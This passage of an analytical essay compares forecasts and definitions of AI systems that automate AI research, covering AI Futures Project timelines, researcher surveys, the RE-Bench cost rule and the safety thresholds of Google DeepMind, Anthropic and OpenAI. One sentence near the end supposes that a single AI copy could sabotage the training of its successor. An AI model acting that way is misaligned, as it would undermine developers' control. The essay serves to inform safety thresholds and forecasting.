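With Lifland's estimates of its inputs, the December 2025 model gives a median date of late 2030 for an AC and a date of about December 2031 for an SC, roughly a year later. That gap is only approximate, because the AC date is the median of many simulations, while the SC date comes from a single run with every input at its median. It fits the corrected AI 2027 estimates, in which going from human cost and speed to the 30-fold requirements takes 0.7 to 1.9 years.

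Comparing dates for the same milestone better shows how the forecasters' views changed. With its inputs at their medians, the simpler of the two AI 2027 timelines models, which extrapolates time horizons, put the SC in January 2027, almost five years earlier than the new model did. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the difference to the new model's smaller speed-up from AI before the SC arrives. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated how much early AIs would help. Revised estimates of other inputs, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute each added about a year.

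The headline date moved from January 2027 for an SC in one model to late 2030 for an AC in the other, a delay of less than four years. Because an AC is an easier milestone than an SC, comparing only these dates understates the change in the forecast by about a year.

The forecasters adjust the model's results to get their personal forecasts. These are Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates:

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
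|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's December median was mid-2032 in the original announcement but early 2032 in the April update. Either way, the uncertainty was much larger than the gap between an AC and an SC. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it wouldn't arrive until after 2085.

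The April 2026 revision reflected a change of view about how fast time horizons were doubling. After the AI Futures Project got new data from METR, including results for Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months per doubling to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon needed for an AC from three years to one. This changed only the guess about which METR score would correspond to an AC, which still had to replace the same staff. At four months per doubling, the lower score would arrive about six months sooner, a bit over a third of the total change in Kokotajlo's median.

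By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were less willing to rely on time horizons, partly because it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an AC. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight. In the simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an AC. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts an AC in about May 2028. Using the full model's 32x instead adds less than four months.

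Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 story, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. An AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. Counting from the story's publication in April 2025, both dates imply that OpenBrain has an AC around December 2026, only three months before its SC. The choice between AC and SC as the milestone affects the date less when AI is already improving very quickly.

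Since the August update, the forecasts also assume that AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. The forecasters hadn't previously agreed on this assumption, though some were already making it. A forecaster could therefore give an earlier date than before without having changed their mind about the technology or the definition.

In November, Lifland and colleagues focused on the SAR and made a much larger revision. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Now they all thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35–65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028. Since a SAR must also be an AC, their forecast implies an AC would probably arrive by the end of 2027. Comparing Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date for an AC with the 2027 date for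 a SAR therefore understates how much the forecast changed.

The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched it, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates in the second half of 2027, although one based on employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.

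METR's estimate concerns the pace of research at a company that can use as much compute as it chooses for AI workers. It is good evidence that AI is already useful to researchers, but much weaker evidence that AI could soon replace them on 1% of present-day compute. An AI that had the best researcher's taste but needed 3% of that compute could speed up research a great deal and still not meet the strict definition of a SAR.

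## Parity with human wages in surveys, economic models and benchmarks

Human cost parity, which only compares an AI's cost with a human's, is older and simpler than a condition on a company's compute. People can apply it without knowing how many chips or employees a company has, so it also suits surveys, economic models and benchmarks.

### "Better and more cheaply"

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues have surveyed AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) since 2016. They say HLMI exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the answers of 352 researchers, explains that machines doing all tasks more cost-effectively would have profound social consequences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues,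 2024) describes a fall 2023 survey that kept the same definition. In that survey, 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those contacted.

This is stricter than cost parity, because machines must be better than people as well as cheaper. A machine that did a job exactly as well as a person for a tenth of the price wouldn't qualify. Machines must also be cheaper at every task, so HLMI wouldn't have arrived if they still cost more than people at a single task, even one they did well.

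The word "unaided" excludes machines that need a person to check their work, however low the total cost. But respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could arrive years before employers replaced any workers with it.

Grace and colleagues also asked about occupations, which they defined as fully automatable when unaided machines can do them better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that this is true of all occupations. AI researcher was one of the four occupations they named, so the survey included an early version of the automated-researcher milestone, with a wage condition instead of a compute budget.

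| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labor | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation. Grace and colleagues calculated the 50% dates by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%, rather than by taking the median answer.

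The dates are now mainly of historical interest, and they are weak evidence of how the cost condition affected forecasts. Both milestones require machines to be cheaper than people, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the 2023 dates are about 70 years apart. Forecasts also depended on the form of the question: respondents who gave the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Differences this large make it hard to know how much attention respondents paid to the words "more cheaply".

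The same survey asked about 39 narrower tasks without any cost condition. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year. One task was to carry out a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The average forecast gave this a 50% chance of being feasible within 19 years. A system that wrote such papers for $1 million each would meet this standard, but it wouldn't make the occupation of AI researcher fully automatable.

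A later survey got much earlier dates. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the answers of 421 people, collected around the end of 2024. Its version of HLMI covers "every cognitive task", which leaves out manual work. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Most had found the survey through a newsletter and posts on X, so they may have been unusually bullish about AI.

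### When AI can "readily" do a task

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, bases its cost condition on profit instead of wages. Its median estimate is that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them.

A task counts only if AI can "readily" do it. Davidson defines this to mean that organizations could profitably make the engineering and workflow changes the AI needs to do the task in practice, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

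An AI can reach cost parity without being profitable to adopt. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year for its bookkeeping, and an AI would do it equally well for $90,000. If adapting the firm's software and procedures cost $200,000, it would take 20 years of savings to recover that. Conversely, an AI that cost $120,000 a year might still be worth adopting if it caught errors that cost the firm $50,000 a year.

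The one-year limit tends to shorten the takeoff because it delays the 20% mark more than the 100% mark. An AI that can do only part of a job often requires a company to reorganize the rest of the job around it, which may take more than a year. A more capable AI that can do the whole job may need less reorganization. Davidson notes that the limit therefore narrows the capability gap between the two marks.

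Davidson also distinguishes *performing* tasks from *automating* them. AI can perform a task if a single copy can readily do it, and can automate the task only if there is also enough compute to replace everyone who does it. The compute requirement changes Davidson's takeoff estimates by less than a year, because compute for running AIs is rarely scarce in the model. The model also implies that AIs will do tasks much more cheaply than people.

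Running costs matter more if a company uses extra compute at runtime to make up for a smaller training run. In Davidson's example, a company trains an AI with a hundredth of the compute needed to train one that can do all cognitive tasks. It then runs this weaker AI on enough chips for 100 billion copies of the stronger one, and perhaps gets as much work done as 1 billion of those copies would. The company gets the work sooner but uses 100 times as much runtime compute, so whether the tasks count as automated could depend on the price of compute.

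### The RE-Bench rule

RE-Bench is METR's set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a program run faster on a chip. A scoring program gives the starting code 0 and an engineer's reference solution 1, and better solutions can score above 1. The more detailed of Lifland and Jurkovic's two forecasts of the superhuman coder starts from the date when AI "saturates" RE-Bench, which they define as averaging 1.5 on five of the problems. They think this is roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours. The best score Epoch AI counted by the end of 2025 was 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

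An AI could raise its score by making thousands of attempts, so Lifland and Jurkovic limit its spending. They take their rule from Binksmith and colleagues' survey, which allows the AI no more compute than "could be purchased with the wages needed to pay a human" for the same result.

The rule's procedure for calculating the limit uses the number of solved questions, so it's easiest to apply to a benchmark whose answers are right or wrong. Suppose an AI solves six of the ten questions in a benchmark.

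1. Estimate what it would cost to have humans solve each question, including any extra cost of getting past failures, and rank the questions by cost. Say the costs are $50, $100, $150, $200, $300, $400, $600, $1,000, $2,000 and $5,000.
2. Add up the costs of the six cheapest questions, because the AI solved six. This comes to $1,200.
3. For each of the four questions the AI didn't solve, add the cost of the most expensive question among those six. That is four times $400, or $1,600.

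The third step treats humans as if they had a fixed budget of $400 per question. They would solve the six cheapest questions for a total of $1,200 and spend the full $400 on each of the other four before giving up. The AI can therefore spend up to $2,800 on all ten questions, including its failures. Without this step, the AI would have to cover its failures out of $1,200, a figure that leaves out what humans would spend on theirs.

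The limit rises with the number of questions solved:

| Questions solved | Human cost of that many of the cheapest questions | Added for unsolved questions | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $500 | $1,200 | $1,700 |
| 6 | $1,200 | $1,600 | $2,800 |
| 8 | $2,800 | $2,000 | $4,800 |
| 10 | $9,800 | $0 | $9,800 |

If the AI could solve six questions for $2,500 and eight for $6,000, only the score of six would count. The cost limit depends on how many questions the AI solves, regardless of which ones. Humans would charge $9,300 for the six most expensive questions, but an AI that solved those six would still have a limit of $2,800. The rule compares the AI's cost with the cheapest way for humans to get the same score, which disadvantages an AI whose strengths are on other questions.

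Applying the rule requires cost estimates that are often unavailable. Binksmith and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model a score of 24% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, but marked the score as unconfirmed. They had to estimate the costs of o3 and human mathematicians, then interpolate to find a score at which o3 would stay within the limit.

Limiting AIs to human cost and speed may not have lowered their success rates much in 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that an AI that succeeded 40% of the time within those limits would succeed only 45–50% of the time if it could take ten times as long. The limits matter more for agents that can use a large budget more effectively.

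### Which wage and which costs

The cost of getting a result from humans depends on whom the company hires. Binksmith and colleagues estimate that a skilled engineer's median eight-hour run on RE-Bench scores 0.66 and costs $1,500, while the best of eight such runs scores 1.27 and costs $10,000. An AI that scored about 1.2 for $5,000 would cost half as much as hiring eight engineers and score slightly lower.

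But a single run at the 90th percentile scores 1.22, and Binksmith and colleagues note that hiring stronger people might be cheaper than keeping the best of several runs. If a company could get that score from one excellent engineer for $3,000, the $5,000 AI would fail. Some of the best runs were probably lucky, however, so the company couldn't count on repeating the score.

None of these estimates covers the human cost of scoring 1.5, the score required for saturation. Binksmith and colleagues think people given a week per task could average at most 1.5 to 1.8. Five days at $1,500 a day would cost $7,500 per task, but a median engineer might never reach 1.5, so the spending limit for saturation is largely a guess.

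The estimates also include the cost of renting chips for the engineers' experiments, although the rule is only about wages. At the end of 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 for about $1,300, less than the $1,500 for a median engineer. If, hypothetically, $400 of that $1,500 was for chips, the wages would be $1,100, and Claude's $1,300 would exceed a limit based on wages alone.

Claude's score on each task came from the best of 128 half-hour attempts, selected by the scoring program. The $1,300 covers all 128 attempts, at about $10 each. The survey allowed this method for RE-Bench because the human engineers could use the scoring program too. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it allowed only single attempts, because engineers don't usually have the tests that will decide whether their solution is right.

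Most research has no scoring program, so a person has to work out which attempts succeeded. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an engineer a day and cost $1,500, and each attempt costs $200 in compute. It needs two attempts on average, which cost $400. If an engineer spends an hour checking each attempt, the total is about $780. If each check takes half a day, the total is $1,900, and it would be cheaper for the engineer to do the task.

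The RE-Bench rule counts only compute, so this AI would pass it either way. Davidson's condition takes checking into account, because checking affects profit. Under Grace and colleagues' definition, the AI wouldn't qualify even if checking took a minute, because the definition requires it to work unaided.

A cost condition should also specify whether it uses the price of the AI or the cost of running it. For example, a task might cost $2,000 at API prices but use only $800 worth of chip time, while a human would do it for $1,500. The AI is then more expensive than the human for a customer but cheaper for the company that built it. But if that company has no spare chips, using them for its own task means turning away a customer who would have paid $2,000, so the AI isn't really cheaper for the company either.

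### Whether a wage is the right limit

The best argument for cost parity is that it marks the point where replacing people starts to save money. Parity is also much easier to test than a requirement about a whole workforce, because costs can be compared on a single task. Google DeepMind uses a similar standard, comparable cost, in one of its safety thresholds.

This argument works well for labor that is easy to hire. If a company can get as many competent engineers as it wants for $1,500 a day, it has little reason to pay $5,000 for an AI to do the same work at the same speed. Top AI researchers are much harder to find, and a company that can't hire more of them at the going rate may value their work at far more than their wages.

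Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. If ten more excellent researchers, at $1 million a year each, would make that compute 1% more productive, the improvement would be worth about $50 million a year. If OpenAI couldn't find ten such people, it would gain by paying $30 million a year for an AI that did the same work, even though this is three times what the people would cost. It might also pay more for speed, if finishing a project months earlier put it ahead of a competitor.

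The difference between wages and value matters most if the first AIs that can do research are expensive. Jurkovic's best guess in 2025 was that the first systems with a superhuman coder's skills would have to become 10 to 100 times cheaper before they cost less per hour of work than a human engineer. Jurkovic also thought it plausible that developers would keep the first such systems cheap to run. If they are expensive, a company could rely on AI for some of its most valuable research well before the AI reaches parity with human wages.

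## Company thresholds and goals, with and without a cost condition

AI companies set their own thresholds in their safety policies, and a model that reaches one is supposed to get stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published such policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each include thresholds for AI that automates or speeds up AI research. One of Google DeepMind's two thresholds includes a cost condition, as does one of Anthropic's two alternative tests. OpenAI's thresholds have no cost condition.

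### Google DeepMind: from "a fraction" to "comparable"

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has an automation threshold, for a model that can do AI researchers' work, and an acceleration threshold, for a model that makes AI progress much faster. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says that the two abilities would probably appear together, but that either could increase some risks without the other.

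Google DeepMind has changed the cost condition in its automation threshold twice. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) described a model that could fully automate AI R&D "at a fraction of human labor costs". Less than nine months later, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) required only "a competitive cost". The current wording, "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs", first appeared in September 2025 in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025). *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, keeps that wording and was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026).

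| Version | Work the AI can automate | Cost condition | Acceleration threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | The whole AI R&D pipeline | A fraction of human labor costs | Could greatly speed up research if widely used, e.g. algorithmic progress 3x as fast |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | The whole AI R&D pipeline | Competitive with humans who use AI tools | Can speed up AI progress or has done so, e.g. to 2x the 2020–2024 rate |
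| 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) | The work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities | Approximately comparable, with all costs included | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |

Overall, the cost condition has become easier to meet. An AI that did the work for 90% of what people cost would probably have been too expensive under version 1.0, where "a fraction" presumably means a small fraction. It would qualify under version 3.1, and an AI that cost 10% more than people might qualify too.

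Version 2.0 was stricter than it looks, because it compared the AI with people who use AI tools. Suppose an engineer costs $1,500 a day, and using $600 worth of AI a day triples the engineer's output. A day's worth of unaided work then costs $700. An AI that did the same work alone for $1,000 would be cheaper than an unaided engineer, but it wouldn't be competitive with this one. Version 3.0 dropped the explicit comparison, although Google's researchers do use AI tools and "all-inclusive costs" presumably include the cost of those tools.

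The framework doesn't define "all-inclusive", and whether an AI meets the cost condition can depend on whether the term covers experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. For example, a team might spend $10 million a year on salaries and $90 million on experiments. An AI that did the same work with the same experiments for $20 million would cost twice as much as the people, but the total would rise only from $100 million to $110 million, which is "approximately comparable". If the AI had worse research taste and needed twice as many experiments, the total would be $200 million, and the AI would fail the condition even if it cost nothing to run.

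The current version also refers to "any team" instead of the whole R&D pipeline. This most naturally means that the AI could replace whichever team Google picked. Google might not have enough chips for the AI to replace all its teams at once, and the framework sets no compute budget that would settle whether it could.

Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.1 gives a reason for the new cost wording. A commentary from the research organization GovAI, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), suggests that the company could better justify its choice of thresholds in general.

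The acceleration threshold has never mentioned cost, but it has changed in a way that matters more for safety. In version 1.0 it covered a model that *could* speed up research if people used it widely. Since version 3.0, it has covered only a model that *has* sped up AI progress, so Google can't reach it until the acceleration has happened. The threshold also no longer gives numerical examples, so "substantially" could mean 1.5x or 3x. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research.

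### Anthropic: five times the cost or twice the progress

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, Anthropic's models reach the threshold for automated AI research if they can do the jobs of all the company's research engineers and scientists at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as "within a factor of 5", or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

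The factor of 5 presumably means that the AI can cost up to five times as much as the staff. If Anthropic had 1,000 researchers and engineers who cost $375,000 a year each (made-up numbers), the AI could cost nearly $1.9 billion a year. The AI Futures Project's budget for an automated coder, 5% of Anthropic's compute, is close to that, at about $2 billion. But Anthropic's limit depends on the cost of its staff, so hiring another 1,000 people would double it without changing the 5% budget.

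Anthropic's limit of five times human cost is much looser than Google DeepMind's. An AI that could replace every researcher at four times human cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but presumably not Google DeepMind's.

For the second test, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as before, with two years' progress in one. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. A year at double the rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

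Automated research mainly improves algorithms. If compute still grew only threefold in that year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach the 81-fold total, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. With these numbers, an AI that only speeds up work on algorithms has to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace of AI progress overall. The "3X" in Google DeepMind's first version, which was about algorithms, and the "2x" in its second, which was about AI progress, may therefore describe similar accelerations.

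Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Their experiments might still take as long to run.

The second test compares progress with two baseline rates, both without significant help from AI. Progress must be twice as fast as the rate Anthropic would "expect" and twice as fast as the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation rather than, say, more staff or chips.

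METR estimates that AI caused perhaps 80% of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. On that estimate, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as in the past, so the current pace is only about 1.7 times what today's staff and chips would achieve alone. The current pace meets the test if the "expected" rate is a continuation of the old trend, but not if that rate is adjusted for Anthropic's larger staff and greater compute.

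Anthropic hasn't always had a cost condition. From March 2025, its policy had separate thresholds for fully automating entry-level research and for dramatically accelerating progress, and Anthropic's summary of them doesn't mention cost. By February 2026, the company was finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed the entry-level threshold. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't, but said such judgments were becoming more subjective than it would like. It rewrote the whole policy two weeks later.

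In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the current threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's amended prospectus, which bases the decision "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. These statements are compatible because the test lets Anthropic act on progress it only expects. Zinner describes the test as the one about doubling the pace of progress, so the decision apparently didn't depend on whether AI could replace the staff at any price.

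In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI: a fifth of the time

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, and neither mentions cost. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

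OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is fully automated AI research, which has two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a full-generation model improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

The leading indicator depends only on skill, so an agent that outdid the best scientists would count even if it cost $50 million per project and OpenAI could afford only a handful of projects. The lagging indicator depends on results, and it is hard to meet and comes late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the indicator was met. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. If OpenAI waited for the lagging indicator, it would halt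 well after the acceleration began.

### How a threshold on results covers cost

A threshold on results doesn't need a cost condition to exclude an AI that is far too expensive. Suppose a company would need 5,000 copies of an AI researcher to double its pace of progress. At $10 million a year per copy, they would cost $50 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current annual spending on compute. At $200,000 per copy, they would cost $1 billion a year. The two AIs might be equally skilled, but the company could afford enough copies of only the cheaper one.

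However, companies differ in what they would consider too expensive. At $2 million per copy, the 5,000 copies would cost $10 billion, about a quarter of what Anthropic spends on compute. A company in a close race might pay that by serving fewer customers. It would then pass a test based on results, even though its AI costs several times as much as human researchers and would fail a test based on human wages.

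An AI can also be skilled and cheap to run without producing results, because the company may not have enough chips to test the AI's ideas or may not be using it widely yet. OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026, for example, didn't change the model's skill or running cost, but they probably reduced what the company got out of it. A model that Google has built but barely used wouldn't meet Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold, because it hasn't accelerated anything, even though someone who stole it could use it as much as they liked.

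### OpenAI's research intern and researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (AI chips), and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the researcher as a system that could complete larger research projects on its own. Altman added that the company might fail completely at these goals.

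The number of GPUs indicates the scale of the planned system, but it isn't a cost condition because it doesn't specify how much research the GPUs should produce. At a made-up price of $2 per GPU-hour, 200,000 GPUs would cost $3.5 billion a year, enough to employ more than 9,000 engineers at $375,000 each. The system would be far cheaper than human engineers if it did the work of 50,000 of them and far more expensive if it did the work of 1,000, but in both cases it could be called an intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

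It is also a lot of compute by the standards of the forecasters' definitions. Even if each GPU were only as powerful as an H100, 200,000 of them would have been about 11% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project would let an automated coder use only 5%.

When OpenAI declared the first goal met in September 2026, its definition of an intern didn't specify a number of GPUs. OpenAI's published data fit a supervised intern better than a replacement for its staff, because people still had to step in on many of the longer tasks.

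The two goals are therefore mainly about skill and independence. The March 2028 date would be easier to interpret if OpenAI also specified a cost. Pachocki's description would fit both a system that could complete one large project at enormous expense and a system that could run a thousand such projects at once, but the two would affect the pace of research very differently.

### "Powerful AI" and the training cluster

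Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, uses the term "powerful AI" for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work independently for hours, days or weeks. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei adds the condition that the company can run millions of instances of the model on the computing cluster used to train it, with each instance taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls the result "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

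The compute budget here is the whole training cluster. That could be much more than 5% of a company's compute, and the number of copies doesn't depend on how many people the company employs. But reusing the cluster has an opportunity cost, because the chips can't train the next model while they run this one.

A training cluster can run so many copies because, as a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, while running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it processes. If the chips are equally efficient at both, a cluster can process three times as many tokens in a given period as it could train on. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model takes proportionally more operations in both cases.

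Suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days (made-up numbers). Over the next 100 days, the same cluster could produce 90 trillion tokens, or about 10 million a second. Dean's figures imply that humans think at about 13 tokens a second, so the cluster could run 800,000 copies at human speed or 80,000 at ten times human speed. Amodei's description requires at least two million copies at ten times human speed, which would need 260 million tokens a second, about 25 times what the cluster could produce.

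This estimate could be too high or too low. Chips usually do less arithmetic per second when they run a model than when they train it, because they spend more time reading memory, so the cluster would run fewer copies. But companies now also spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, so they use a larger cluster for a model of a given size, and that cluster could run more copies.

Amodei's workforce would be far larger than the one in AI 2027. OpenBrain's 200,000 copies do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times, or 1.5 million at normal speed. Two million copies of Amodei's AI at ten times human speed would be equivalent to 20 million people if the speeds were comparable, but they aren't quite. Amodei's range is based on how fast AI models read and write, whereas AI 2027's superhuman coder has to finish tasks 30 times as fast. Amodei notes that the physical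 world, or the software the AI works with, may slow it down.

Amodei's condition on the number and speed of copies is more of a prediction than a test. He expected computing clusters to be large enough by about 2027 to run the copies once a model was skilled enough. When Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, it listed the AI's skills and independence but not the number of copies or their speed. If the first such model needed far more computing per task than Amodei assumed, it could match Anthropic's list and still be too expensive to run in as many copies as he described.

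### What a safety threshold needs that a forecast doesn't

For a safety threshold, being a year late is usually worse than being a year early, although in a forecast the two errors are the same size. This is because protections such as better security take a long time to build, and a company needs them in place before the danger arrives. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) treats the point at which AI agents become strong independent researchers as a deadline for preparing safety, security and governance measures.

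A cost condition delays that deadline. Suppose the cost of automating a team's work falls tenfold each year, a hypothetical rate. An AI that costs five times as much as the team will match the team's cost in a little over eight months, so Anthropic's factor of 5 gives about eight months more warning than a threshold set at cost parity. If "a fraction" in Google DeepMind's first version meant a tenth, that threshold would have been reached a year after parity. By this measure, the later change to "comparable" costs made the threshold safer, because it would be reached earlier.

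Ignoring cost would give the earliest warning, but it could come too early. At the same made-up rate, an AI that cost 1,000 times as much as the team would take three years to match the team's cost. Google DeepMind recommends very strong security for models that reach its automation threshold, and acknowledges that this may substantially slow innovation. A company that had to keep up that security for three years, while nobody could afford to use the model widely, would have a good reason to weaken its policy.

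A cost condition ties the threshold to the AI's probable effect on the pace of research, but comparing the AI's cost with the company's own wages makes less sense when the danger is that someone steals the model. A government can't hire Google's best researchers at their Google salaries, so it might be willing to pay ten times as much to run a stolen model that could replace them. Google DeepMind notes that most of its threat models for AI research involve well-resourced actors. Having enough chips to run the model at all matters more to them than the cost.

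This suggests using two thresholds instead of one ideal price. The first could trigger preparations once an AI had the skill, at almost any cost, and the second could trigger the most expensive protections once the AI was nearly affordable or research was speeding up. Google DeepMind already sets an "alert threshold" slightly before each main threshold, and Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections. Neither company explicitly makes the earlier threshold independent of cost.

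A threshold also has to be checkable. A company must decide whether a model has reached it, while forecasters can disagree about a definition for years without much harm. Outsiders can't easily check "all-inclusive costs", because they don't know what the company pays for staff, chips and experiments. Results aren't much easier to check. Even with extensive non-public data from Anthropic, METR concluded only that it was plausible that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold.

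Results are still worth including, because a test of only whether AI can replace the staff could miss a large acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

Some dangers don't depend on cost or the pace of research. A single expensive copy of an AI could sabotage the training of its successor if it had enough access. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have separate thresholds, with no cost condition, for AI that might undermine human control or carry out sabotage.

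## How falling prices and rising token use move the milestones

An AI that misses a cost condition this year may meet it next year without getting any smarter, because the price of a fixed level of skill falls by a large factor each year. But the cost of a single task at the frontier can rise at the same time, because the best models often reason for longer than their predecessors and people give them longer tasks. How long a cost condition delays a milestone depends largely on how much the first AIs with the necessary skill cost to run and how quickly that cost falls.

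### The price of a fixed level of skill

For its 2025 study of prices, Epoch AI chose a benchmark score, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It then found each model that reached the score at a lower price per token than any earlier model had, and fitted an exponential curve to those models' prices. It did this for six benchmarks, using several scores on most of them. The price per token for a given score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, with a median of 50.

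GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 beat GPT-4's science score at $0.12 per million tokens. That is a 312-fold drop in 21 months, or about 27x a year. These rates are less exact than they look. Epoch AI gives 40x a year because its fitted curve starts at $53 and ends at $0.08.

The estimates of the fastest price declines are also the least reliable. Some are based on only four models released within seven months. For example, the price of matching GPT-4o on a set of math problems fell from $7.50 to $0.12 between May and December 2024, and converting that to an annual rate means assuming that the price would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months. When Epoch AI dropped all data from before January 2024, the median decline rose from 50x to 200x per year, but it cautioned that the fastest declines might not last.

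Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They use so many more tokens than other models that comparing them by price per token would be misleading. The best coding agents are now reasoning models, so cost per answer is a better measure than price per token.

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of math, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13x a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this is about four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing fell.

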